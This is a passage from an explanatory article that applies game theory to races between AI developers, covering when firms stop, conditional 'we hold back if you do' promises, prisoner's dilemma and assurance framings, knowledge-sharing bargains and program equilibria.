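stopping first is worth less than racing, so neither firm wants to stop first if it expects the other to race. Racing forever then sustains itself, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, but neither can bring it about alone.

In this example, news has to be very slow to cause that outcome. At a rate of 1/15, news takes 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, while a disaster happens after one unit on average if the race continues. News would reach the rival before a disaster only about once in 16 attempts. That is enough to make stopping first as good as racing, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much.

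The required rate is higher if a firm's own progress is more profitable or firms are less patient. It is lower if the technology is more dangerous or a rival's progress does more damage, since both make racing less attractive.

Above the threshold, the race always ends, but not necessarily at once. A firm that expects its rival to stop may keep going until it has confirmation, because it improves its own technology in the meantime. If the rival has already stopped, this plan of waiting to verify is worth

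(r + w)/(r × (w + r + h − a)),

which is less than the 10 from stopping together but more than the value of stopping first.

The two firms are then in a war of attrition, in which each would like the other to stop first. Faster news shortens it by reducing the reward for holding out. If time is measured in years and news takes a month on average, a firm's payoff is about 0.5 higher if it stops second than if it stops first. A month in which both keep racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when news is fast enough, the expected distance by which firms pass the ceiling is of the same order as the average delay.

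So late news is manageable if each firm knows that the other would respond sensibly. It becomes more serious when a firm doubts that its rival would respond at all.

### When the rival might never stop

In the last version of the model, each firm either is rational and acts on the payoffs above, or never stops, whatever it learns. Neither firm knows the other's type. Trust is the odds a firm assigns to its rival being rational. If the firm puts that probability at p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8 percent.

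Rational firms can now end the race in two ways. They may both stop at an agreed time, without waiting for news. Or one may stop first and rely on the other to follow when it hears. Either way, a firm that stops against a rival that never will gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 from racing, a loss of 0.44. For the gamble to be worthwhile, a rational rival has to make up for that loss:

- Stopping together requires odds × (10 − value of waiting to verify) ≥ 0.44.
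- Stopping first beats racing if odds × (value of stopping first − 1.18) ≥ 0.44.

These conditions create three regions. They apply as stated when stopping together requires less trust than stopping first.

**With low trust**, neither condition holds. Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, because if one firm stopped, its rival would probably keep racing.

**With medium trust**, rational firms have one equilibrium in which both stop immediately and another in which they race forever. Each firm would stop if it expected the other to stop at the same time, but neither is willing to stop first, and doing so would not change a pessimistic rival's mind.

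If each firm has high trust that its rival would also stop, stopping first is better than racing forever, so a certain race to disaster is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms may still both keep racing, but the probability of that is at most (required odds ÷ actual odds)², where the odds are those of the rival also stopping and the required odds are the minimum that makes stopping first worthwhile. If the actual odds are twice the required odds, the probability is at most 25 percent.

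### Why faster news can make things worse

When firms can learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But waiting to verify also becomes more attractive, since a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped has little reason to risk stopping before then. This waiting can prevent firms from stopping together.

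The table shows this for odds of 0.09. Each entry is the expected payoff, allowing for a rival that may never stop. The payoff for waiting to verify is based on the assumption that a rational rival stops at the agreed time.

| Rate of news, w | Race forever | Stop together | Wait to verify | Stop first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | Stopping together or racing |
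| 1 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Only racing |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

At a rate of 0.3, a rational firm that expects its rival to stop now does best to stop now too. At a rate of 1, it would rather wait for confirmation that the rival has stopped. The rival reasons the same way, so confirmation never comes and both keep racing. At a rate of 2, the rival responds quickly enough for a firm to gain by stopping first.

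Stopping together breaks down when the rate at which a stop is revealed rises above about 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only at about 1.79. Between these two rates, neither way of ending the race works.

The improvement is also quite weak just above 1.79. At a rate of 2, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 90 percent, according to the paper.

Faster news can destroy coordination and then restore it as it gets faster still, but with the paper's parameters this happens only if a firm thinks its rival has between about a 7 and a 12 percent chance of being rational. Above that range, as news gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together breaks down. Below about 5 percent, no speed of news makes stopping first worthwhile.

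These percentages are low because racing is so dangerous in this example that even a small chance of a response justifies stopping. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1 and everything else unchanged, the problematic range moves to between about 34 and 42 percent. A developer that sees less danger in racing needs much more trust before it will stop.

The results also describe what happens when both firms are rational, which may be unlikely. If the odds that a firm is rational are 0.09, and the firms' types are independent, both are rational less than 1 percent of the time. In almost every other case, at least one firm keeps racing until disaster, even if the other behaves perfectly. Better monitoring can't make such a firm stop, though it can help a willing rival respond.

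Fast news is clearly useful when firms trust each other more. If each firm thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of being rational, and news of a stop takes a month on average to arrive, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 0.3 percent. Waiting to verify would keep them from stopping at the same time, but one would gain by stopping first, and the other would stop when it heard.

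What a rival doubts therefore matters to a developer considering stopping first. If the rival is willing to stop but slow to find out that the first mover has stopped, the first mover should make its stop easy to verify. If the rival thinks that others will never stop, a visible stop by the first mover removes that doubt. But the first mover has to stop while it still doubts that the rival ever will.

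### If firms could restart

Fudenberg and Koh justify treating a stop as permanent by arguing that rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organizational capacity may cost so much that a firm effectively cannot return. Their argument fits a company that shuts down its frontier research much better than one that postpones a training run.

The responses in the earlier table depend on the stop being permanent. In the third row, the first mover stops at a level of 1.01 and the rival at 2.34. If the first mover could restart, it would want to catch up, because its progress would initially raise its profits at a rate of 1.09 per unit of time. If the danger comes from an unknown level that nobody has reached yet, the first mover could advance to the rival's level of 2.34 without adding risk.

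A rival that expected this could no longer treat its lead as secure, so it might go further before stopping or not stop at all. *Racing to Ruin* leaves this case to future work. The model of reversible pauses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* doesn't cover it either, because a firm in that model can remain dangerous while it pauses.

### If there are more than two firms

The ceiling exists for any number of firms, but it rises as more join. In the market-share example, a firm level with n − 1 rivals has a share of 1/n, so c/2 in the formula becomes c × (1 − 1/n). With the original numbers, the ceiling is 3.5 for two firms, 3.9 for three and 4.3 for five, and the chance of disaster on the way to it is 78, 85 and 89 percent respectively.

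The results on late news and trust cover only two firms, and more rivals would probably make trust harder to sustain. The danger continues if even one rival never stops. If a developer has four rivals and each has an independent 50% chance of stopping in response to the developer's stop, all four will stop only one time in 16.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that market structure matters. In their model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms or giving them ways to commit improves welfare in some environments but not all. Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm results may therefore not hold in a field with several serious competitors.

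### If the danger outlasts development

The assumption that danger ends when both firms stop makes stopping so valuable in the model. An online appendix to *Racing to Ruin* examines two alternative assumptions.

If the hazard is higher when more firms are active, the argument for a ceiling still works, but the ceiling depends on the hazard of one firm racing alone, because the last firm to stop faces only its own danger. If a second firm doubles the hazard, the proof still guarantees only that both firms stop by the point where a lone firm would, even though they run twice the risk while both are racing.

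In the other, the danger remains at its highest level after everyone has stopped. Stopping then prevents only a further increase. If the hazard at time t is λ and it is rising at a rate λ′, the ceiling is the first point at which

rate of profit growth from own progress ≤ λ′/(r + λ).

In the market-share example, the right-hand side is always below k = 0.4, while the left-hand side is 0.8 when the firms are level. The condition never holds, so there is no ceiling, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the firms will stop anywhere.

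Lasting danger doesn't always have this effect. If the hazard grows faster, with k = 1, the ceiling is about 0.7 when danger lasts, compared with 1.4 when it ends with development. Each further step would then put the firms in much greater danger for the rest of their existence, which gives them a strong reason to stop early.

Which version fits AI depends on the main source of danger. Stopping development removes the risk of an accident while building a more capable system. But the risk that people misuse systems already available, or that those systems act on their own, continues after the last developer has stopped.

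*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) connects safety risk to when firms deploy AI. Competition can make firms deploy too early if being first brings an advantage. But firms may also delay to learn from a rival's experience at no cost to themselves. A rival that is waiting to learn this way holds back for a different reason than the firms in *Racing to Ruin* do, and it may lose that reason if the developer it was watching stops before deploying anything.

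## What changes when the promise is "we hold back if you do"?

A developer that stops for good must act before it knows whether its rival will follow. It can avoid this risk by promising instead to hold back only if the rival does. It still commits first, by announcing the rule before the rival chooses, but applies the rule only after seeing what the rival does. In the cases below, the rival makes no promise, which avoids the complications that arise when promises refer to each other.

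In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) separates commitments that fix what a player will do from those that fix how it will respond. "We hold back if you do" is the second kind, and it combines a promise to hold back if the rival does with a threat to race if the rival races.

The first mover needs to bind itself to each half of the promise only if it would otherwise want to do something else. Schelling calls a statement a threat only if the player would prefer not to carry it out when the time came. If the player would want to carry it out anyway, Schelling calls it a warning, and the rival only has to understand the player's interests.

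### Three games

How much has to be binding depends on the payoffs. Each number in the table is a developer's own payoff, and the payoffs are the same for both developers.

| | Both hold | Race alone | Hold alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the first mover promises unconditionally to hold back, the rival races and gets 4, and the first mover gets 0. If the first mover promises to hold back only if the rival does, the rival gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it holds back and both get 3.

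Only the promise to hold back needs to be binding. Once the rival has held back, the first mover could get 4 instead of 3 by racing, so the penalty for breaking the promise must be greater than 1. The first mover would carry out its threat to race anyway, because racing against a racing rival gets it 1, while holding back gets it 0.

Schelling points out that only one player has to be able to make a binding promise, as long as the other acts first. The promise therefore moves the risk from the developer that makes it to the one that has to rely on it.

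**In the assurance game**, or stag hunt, a developer wants to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. An unconditional promise to hold back is enough to get the rival to do the same, because the rival then gets a payoff of 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. The first mover doesn't need to bind itself to either half of the conditional rule, because it would want to follow the rule anyway.

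The two developers can still end up racing if they choose at the same time. With these payoffs, a developer prefers to hold only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to hold. A visible first step removes that doubt. The conditional rule also gives the rival a stronger reason to hold, because racing would get it a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

**In chicken**, the worst outcome for both sides is that both race. If the first mover promises unconditionally to hold back, the rival races and the first mover gets 1. If the first mover instead promises to hold back if the rival does and race if it doesn't, the rival gets 3 for holding back and 0 for racing, so it holds back. But the first mover must then be bound to both halves of the promise, because it would prefer to race if the rival holds back and to hold back if the rival races.

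If only the promise is binding, the rival races because it expects the first mover to give in. If only the threat is binding, the rival expects the first mover to race regardless, so it holds and gets 1 while the first mover gets 4. A purely self-interested first mover would prefer that outcome, and could get it just by committing to race. It would add the promise only if it cared about safety, or if the rival would not give in without the promise. Schelling gives an example of the second case: threatening spies with relentless pursuit won't make them come forward unless the authorities also promise them immunity.

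### When the rule fails

The threat in chicken is dangerous because the rival may not believe it or may make a mistake. The rule gives the first mover 3 if it works and 0 if it fails, compared with 1 for giving in, so it has to work more than one time in three to be worth using. The worse the outcome when both race, the more reliable the rule has to be. If that outcome were a catastrophe, with a payoff of −20 instead of 0, the rule would have to work more than 91 percent of the time.

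In the prisoner's dilemma, a first mover whose threat fails is no worse off than if it had raced from the start, since it gets 1 either way. The danger is that the first mover misreads what the rival has done. It may race against a rival that held, which gives the rival 0, or hold against one that raced, which gives the rival 4. With these payoffs, the rival still prefers to hold if the first mover reads its choice correctly more than two thirds of the time.

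Schelling therefore advises attaching commitments to visible acts and leaving as little room as possible for judgment about whether the other side has complied. In his example, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with good policies and less to the others. It had never fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A developer has the same problem if it promises to go "slower than planned" as long as its rival does too. It would be clearer to promise not to start a training run above a certain size as long as the rival doesn't either, although size only partly measures how cautious a developer is.

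Schelling also recommends dividing a large exchange into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity on condition that the other does, each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one small payment. Developers could similarly extend a pause a few weeks at a time. This works less well if cheating on a single step could decide the race.

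### Matching a rival's speed

Most real choices about caution are a matter of degree, so a developer can also make a conditional promise that sets its speed for each speed its rival might choose. In the earlier model of a prize under a shared hazard, a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and the chance of disaster rises with that total.

Suppose there are two developers and the first mover promises to go at exactly its rival's speed, x. The rival's chance of winning is then one half whatever it does. The total speed is 2x, so the rival's payoff is

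exp(−2x) × (P/2 + K),

where P is the prize and K is the stake. Going faster can only lower this payoff. The rival no longer improves its odds by adding speed, and each unit it adds creates two units of danger because the first mover adds one as well. It faces the same choice as it would if it were setting a common rule for both.

In this simple model, speed is useful only for winning the race, so the rival would slow almost to zero. In Gan's model, where delay is slightly harmful, the best common rule also slows research almost to a stop.

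The table compares commitments for a prize of 2 and a stake of 1. In the third row, the first mover only partly matches its rival. It goes at 0.083 if the rival does. If the rival goes faster or slower than that, the first mover changes its own speed by half as much in the same direction.

| First mover's commitment | First mover's speed | Rival's speed | Chance of no disaster | First mover's payoff | Rival's payoff |
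|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 | 61% | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Best fixed speed | 0.116 | 0.203 | 73% | 1.25 | 1.65 |
| Half matching | 0.083 | 0.083 | 85% | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Full matching | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first mover gains only 0.04 from the best unconditional commitment, but 0.79 from full matching. Both developers also gain equally from matching, so neither has a reason to wait for the other to commit first, unlike when they could only commit to a fixed speed.

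However, the promise is harder to keep, because the more the rule slows the rival, the more the first mover gains by breaking it. If the rival has almost stopped, the first mover can win nearly the whole prize by speeding up slightly, which would raise its payoff from 2 to almost 3.

When the rival's speed is below 0.25, the first mover's best reply is to go faster than the rival. Matching the rival therefore means holding back, and the first mover needs to bind itself only to that promise, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When the rival's speed is above 0.25, the first mover would rather go slower than the rival. For instance, its best reply to a speed of 0.40 is about 0.27. Matching such a fast rival would be a threat that hurts the first mover to carry out, as in chicken, and would leave both in more danger than if the first mover gave in.

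### What a third developer changes

With three developers, a first mover that matches its rivals' speed still can't stop them from racing each other. Suppose it promises to go at the average speed of the other two. If one of them speeds up, the first mover speeds up by half as much, but the other rival doesn't react, so the faster developer still improves its odds.

When the prize and the stake are both 1, all three developers settle at a speed of 0.083, half of what they would choose without the promise. The chance of avoiding disaster rises from 61 to 78 percent, and each developer's payoff rises from 0.81 to 1.04. In the earlier example, an unconditional promise to go at almost this speed lowered the first mover's payoff.

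With N equal developers, matching the average reduces everyone's speed by a fraction of 1/(N − 1). Speed falls by 100% with two developers, 50% with three and 25% with five.

The first mover could instead adopt a stricter rule and promise to match its fastest rival. In the three-developer example, the others could then settle at a speed as low as 0.042, with an 88 percent chance of avoiding disaster. But they could also stay at their original speed of 0.167, because the first mover would not slow down if only one of them slowed down.

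Economists have studied similar offers for public goods, such as a park that everyone can enjoy, whoever pays for it. Suppose each dollar given to the park is worth 60 cents to each of two neighbours. Neither gives anything, because the giver gets back only 60 cents per dollar. If one promises to match the other's gifts, each dollar the other gives puts two dollars into the park, worth $1.20 to the giver.

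Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, showed that identical members of a group can reach the efficient total if they announce how generously they will match each other's contributions before deciding what to give themselves. Varian (1994), in *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods*, found that giving first without conditions does not raise the total and may lower it, because the first person leaves more of the giving to the second. If people instead choose in advance how much to subsidize each other's gifts, the total is efficient.

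Caution in an AI race is also a public good, but a careful developer gives up some of its chance of winning. Matching therefore has to do more here than between the neighbours. It must remove the competitive advantage of being careless as well as increase the benefit of being careful.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether a developer needs a conditional promise depends on which game best models the race it is in. The published argument about this mostly concerns states, especially the United States and China, rather than companies.

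In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets a smaller payoff of B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

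A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better odds and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. Despite its title, the report therefore does not establish which game the real race is.

Suppose, for example, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 2. The payoffs for two values of c are:

| Cost of acceleration, c | Both normal | Accelerate alone | Stay normal alone | Both accelerate | Game |
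|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Assurance game |

In both games a country wants to accelerate if its rival does, so it never needs to bind itself to the threat half of a conditional promise. Abraham and colleagues' conclusion that chicken is unrealistic depends on their assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which they say future work could change. In the first row, the game would become chicken if the second country's acceleration lowered each country's payoff by a further 3. Each would then get only 2 if both accelerated, less than the 3 it would get by staying at a normal pace while its rival accelerated.

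The report also considers a race over many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Both countries stay at the normal pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If they earn the same in the meantime at either pace, the formulas imply that this arrangement holds when

c > (chance that AGI arrives in a round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B).

A country that breaks the arrangement has better odds for only one round, but makes it certain that AGI will eventually arrive in its more dangerous form. Cooperation is therefore possible in the first row of the table, despite the prisoner's dilemma, if AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in any one round. The threat of a renewed race then gives each country a reason to keep its promise, provided that each can see what the other is doing. Cooperation is easier when rounds are shorter, meaning that a country can detect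 and respond to acceleration sooner.

A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues more directly against the usual view. It is answering commentators such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who think that any agreement would be unstable because each side would be so tempted to break away and win. The essay compares racing with a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence. If W is the value of winning safely, D is the size of the loss from a disaster and q is the probability that the winner loses control of its AI, a side that races alone expects

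(1 − q) × W − q × D.

If the other side pauses, pausing gives 0, so it is better to pause if q is greater than W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If the two are equally large, it is 50 percent. Hunter Ash, another opponent of an agreement, gives a similar figure as the minimum for deterrence to work. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to compare winning with a catastrophe. A commenter on the essay noted that leaders who expect superintelligence to extend their own lives might place an unusually high value on winning.

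The essay notes that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival, because a side whose rival is pausing won't lose whether it pauses or races. That is correct about which game the two sides are playing, but fear of losing still makes it harder to trust the other side. With a 20 percent risk of disaster, W = 1 and D = 9, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a side needs to be at least 44 percent sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71 percent sure. The essay accepts that verification and assurance would be the hard part of an agreement.

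### When the front-runner needs only the threat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race in which one state can be ahead. Winning by racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while a pause carries no risk and one state still eventually wins. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, C, can be much larger.

Under one of the paper's settings for technological uncertainty, if the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, which the paper calls the world of "Trust". Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

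A capability gap creates a fourth possibility, called "Subversion", in which the front-runner pauses but the laggard races because this is its best chance to overtake. In the table's example, C = 2 and the gap is 0.2, which gives the front-runner an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Front-runner's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|
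| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Only the front-runner pauses | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Only the laggard pauses | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 |

If the front-runner pauses unconditionally, the laggard gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, so it races. The front-runner could prevent this by committing to pause only if the laggard does, because the laggard would get −0.20 if both raced. The promise to pause if the laggard pauses needs no binding commitment, since the front-runner already prefers that to racing alone. The threat to race if the laggard races does need one, because the front-runner would prefer to keep pausing even then. Schelling uses a game of this kind to illustrate deterrence.

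Carrying out the threat would lower the front-runner's payoff by only 0.06, but it would raise the risk of catastrophe from about 6 to 15 percent. A front-runner that cares about safety for its own sake would find it even harder to make the threat credible, and a laggard that knows this may race anyway.

The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because states increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Its evidence is expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutions, which show concern but do not measure how bad states think a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

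In all of these models, a higher risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but a developer cannot use them to find out which game its rival is in. That uncertainty favours a conditional promise. With the payoffs from the three games above, a rival facing a conditional promise gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing in the prisoner's dilemma, and 4 and 1 in the assurance game. It therefore holds back in both, whereas an unconditional promise would lead it to hold back only in the assurance game.

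### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A front-runner can also offer something other than restraint. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a bargain in which the laggard gives up research and the front-runner shares some of its discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

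In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Each discovery also has some chance of producing "transformative AI", which ends the race and benefits the winner at the loser's expense. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the front-runner shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, the race resumes.

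The laggard gives up its chance of winning in exchange for a growing stock of tested technology, without paying for the research. The front-runner is then sure to win, though it loses some of its exclusive knowledge. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. The threat of a renewed race can keep both to the bargain without any outside authority.

When ordinary AI progress brings small benefits, either the bargain or the laggard's discouragement can prevent a race if the gap is large enough. When these benefits are greater and winning matters a lot, preventing a race may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to win the race, and if the gap is three or more, the front-runner no longer worries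 enough about a race to keep sharing.

Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing knowledge works. As the front-runner continues its research, the gap widens, so the laggard's threat to re-enter the race weakens and the front-runner eventually stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing while it still can, and a front-runner that expects this may never offer to pay. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat stays credible. In other cases, payments work but sharing doesn't.

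Monitoring does not have to be perfect either. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that can do research secretly but risks being exposed by an accident. The bargain can hold if transformative AI is far enough away, or accidents are damaging enough, that cheating isn't worthwhile. If instead the laggard cannot see the front-runner's discoveries, the front-runner can share one at regular intervals. But an unlucky front-runner may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard won't be able to tell bad luck from cheating.

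Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a draft that only restricted the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, including some that could have built such weapons within a decade, insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, and the final treaty included it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them.

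It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the bargain, because security guarantees also discouraged countries from building weapons. Stafford and Trager also cite research in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This problem could be worse with AI, because general advances may be hard to separate from the knowledge needed for the most dangerous systems.

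The bargain also does less for safety than a promise to hold back together. The laggard stops but the front-runner continues its research, so the remaining risk depends on how carefully the front-runner proceeds without a competitor. To put safety first, the front-runner would also have to slow down. In this model, the laggard's restraint allows this but does not require it.

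## What happens when several developers make promises that depend on each other?

In the previous section, only one developer made a conditional promise, and its rival was free to choose what to do. Suppose instead that two developers each announce "we hold back if you do". These promises don't determine whether the two hold back or race. Both developers keep their word if both hold back, but they also keep it if both race, because then neither condition is met.

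Promises that depend on each other can be impossible to keep together. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. A race has the same problem if one developer promises to do whatever its rival does and the rival promises to do the opposite of what the first developer does.

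### Breaking the circle

Having the developers act in a set order solves the problem, as it did in the previous section. If one developer has to act first, the other can carry out its promise in response to a definite action.

Promises that depend on each other can also work if holding back is the default. If each developer says "we hold back until we see you racing", both start by holding back and neither has a reason to change. But if each says "we race until we see you holding back", both race indefinitely.

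Without an order or a default, someone has to read all the promises together and pick an outcome. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) describes one way to do this. Each player submits a rule that gives its action for every combination of the others' actions. The procedure then finds the outcomes that fit all the rules. If every player likes one of these at least as much as the rest, that outcome takes effect. Otherwise everyone gets zero, which is no better than the worst outcome in the game. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if each developer promises to match the other, the promises fit both holding back and both racing. Both developers hold back, because each gets 3 that way and only 1 if both race.

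With several developers, a simple procedure finds the most cautious outcome that fits the promises. It starts by assuming that everyone who made a promise holds back, releases any developer whose condition is not met, and repeats this until nobody else is released. Suppose that, of six developers:

- A, B and C will each hold back if at least three developers do in total;
- D will hold back if at least five do;
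- E will hold back only if all six do;
- F promises nothing.

The procedure starts with five developers holding back. Five is too few for E, and once E is released from its promise, the remaining four are too few for D. Three are enough for A, B and C, so they hold back. If the procedure had started by assuming that everyone races, no condition would have been met and all six would have raced.

Interdependent promises work because each developer is more willing to hold back when more of the others do. They can fail if a developer promises to race when others hold back.

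The penalty for failing to agree also matters. Bastianello and Ismail state that with four or more players, their procedure can sustain any outcome, including very bad ones. The players' rules can be set so that no player can create a new agreement by changing only its own rule, and any player that tries gets zero. Real developers that failed to agree would probably face a much milder penalty, a return to racing.

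### Commitments that read each other

Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to its eventual action. In their example, each shop posts a price and a rule for responding to the other's posted price. AI developers could do this with published plans. Suppose one developer publishes a plan for a training run of 10 units, another publishes a plan for 6, and both promise to match any smaller published plan. The first cuts its run to 6 and the second stays at 6, without either needing to know what the other will finally do.

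Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to computer programs. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Suppose two developers in the prisoner's dilemma both submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise.

The programs match, so both developers hold back and get 3. If one developer submits anything else, the texts differ and the other's program races. The developer that changed its program then gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Both therefore cooperate even though they play only once and can't punish each other in later rounds. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to work from 1984.

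Tennenholtz also proves a result for any number of players. If one player's program differs from the rest, the other programs keep that player's payoff as low as possible. This threat can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least as much as it would get under the punishment.

Requiring identical text is impractical, because two developers whose programs differed by a comma would race. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls equilibria that depend on identical text "very brittle". *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. It works this out by running the other program, which may in turn run the first one. If each step has a 5 percent chance of cooperating outright, the chain ends after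 20 steps on average, and cooperation at the last step leads every earlier step to cooperate too. A rival that always races gets 1.15 on average against this program, compared with 3 for cooperating.

Another program races unless it can find a proof, below a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. According to Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, earlier research found that two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

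Company bylaws could in principle play the same role as programs. Two companies could each adopt a clause requiring restraint as long as the other has an equivalent clause. Someone would have to judge whether the clauses are equivalent and whether either company could quietly repeal its own.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

Kalai and colleagues illustrate their main result with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's type. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer gets a spouse a payoff of 3 instead of 1 if the other spouse also hires one. Otherwise, it does as well as hiring a tough one.

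The equivalent for an AI developer is a rule to hold back only if its rival is bound by the same rule. In the models where a firm stops first, it has to trust its rival to follow. If the rule really binds both sides, a developer that adopts it doesn't need that trust, because it never holds back alone.

The commitment folk theorem generalizes this to any two-player game with a finite number of actions. For each such game, there is a set of voluntary commitments whose equilibria include every combination of payoffs that the players could reach together and that gives each player at least what it can secure for itself. "Voluntary" means that a player can also choose an action without making any commitment.

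In the proof, each player submits three things: a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. The players carry out the plan if both submit the same one. Otherwise each plays its fallback, which is chosen to keep the other's payoff low, so neither gains by naming a different plan. A plan can include a lottery, such as one that decides which of two developers may go ahead. The fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines the lottery's result. If one player picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig it.

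The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that it will happen. Two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, since neither spouse gains by switching alone. Some equilibria are very unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, two developers could sign up to a lottery in which both hold back with probability one third, and otherwise the first races while the second holds back. The first would get 3.67 on average. The second would get 1, the same as it would get in an open race, and could not do better by refusing on its own. Even if the developers no longer have to worry about trust, they still have to bargain over the terms.

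Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two will probably choose the same contract if they can talk first. A well-designed set of commitments could also help. In a preliminary paper, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims that a suitable protocol can always reach an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. An efficient outcome isn't necessarily safe, though, because in the prisoner's dilemma it is also efficient for one developer to race while the other holds back.

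These results also depend on each side being able to read the other's commitment. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. In their computer experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that occurred when more successful programs spread at the expense of others. If the programs have no information about each other, the players face the original game.

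*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when players have private information about themselves, conditional commitments can achieve only outcomes in which no player gains by misrepresenting that information. So an agreement whose terms depend on who is ahead won't work if developers gain by lying about their progress.

### Pledges that bind once enough have signed

A threshold pledge takes effect once K of N developers have signed it. This avoids circular dependence between the promises because the condition is the number of signatures, which anyone can count before the pledge takes effect.

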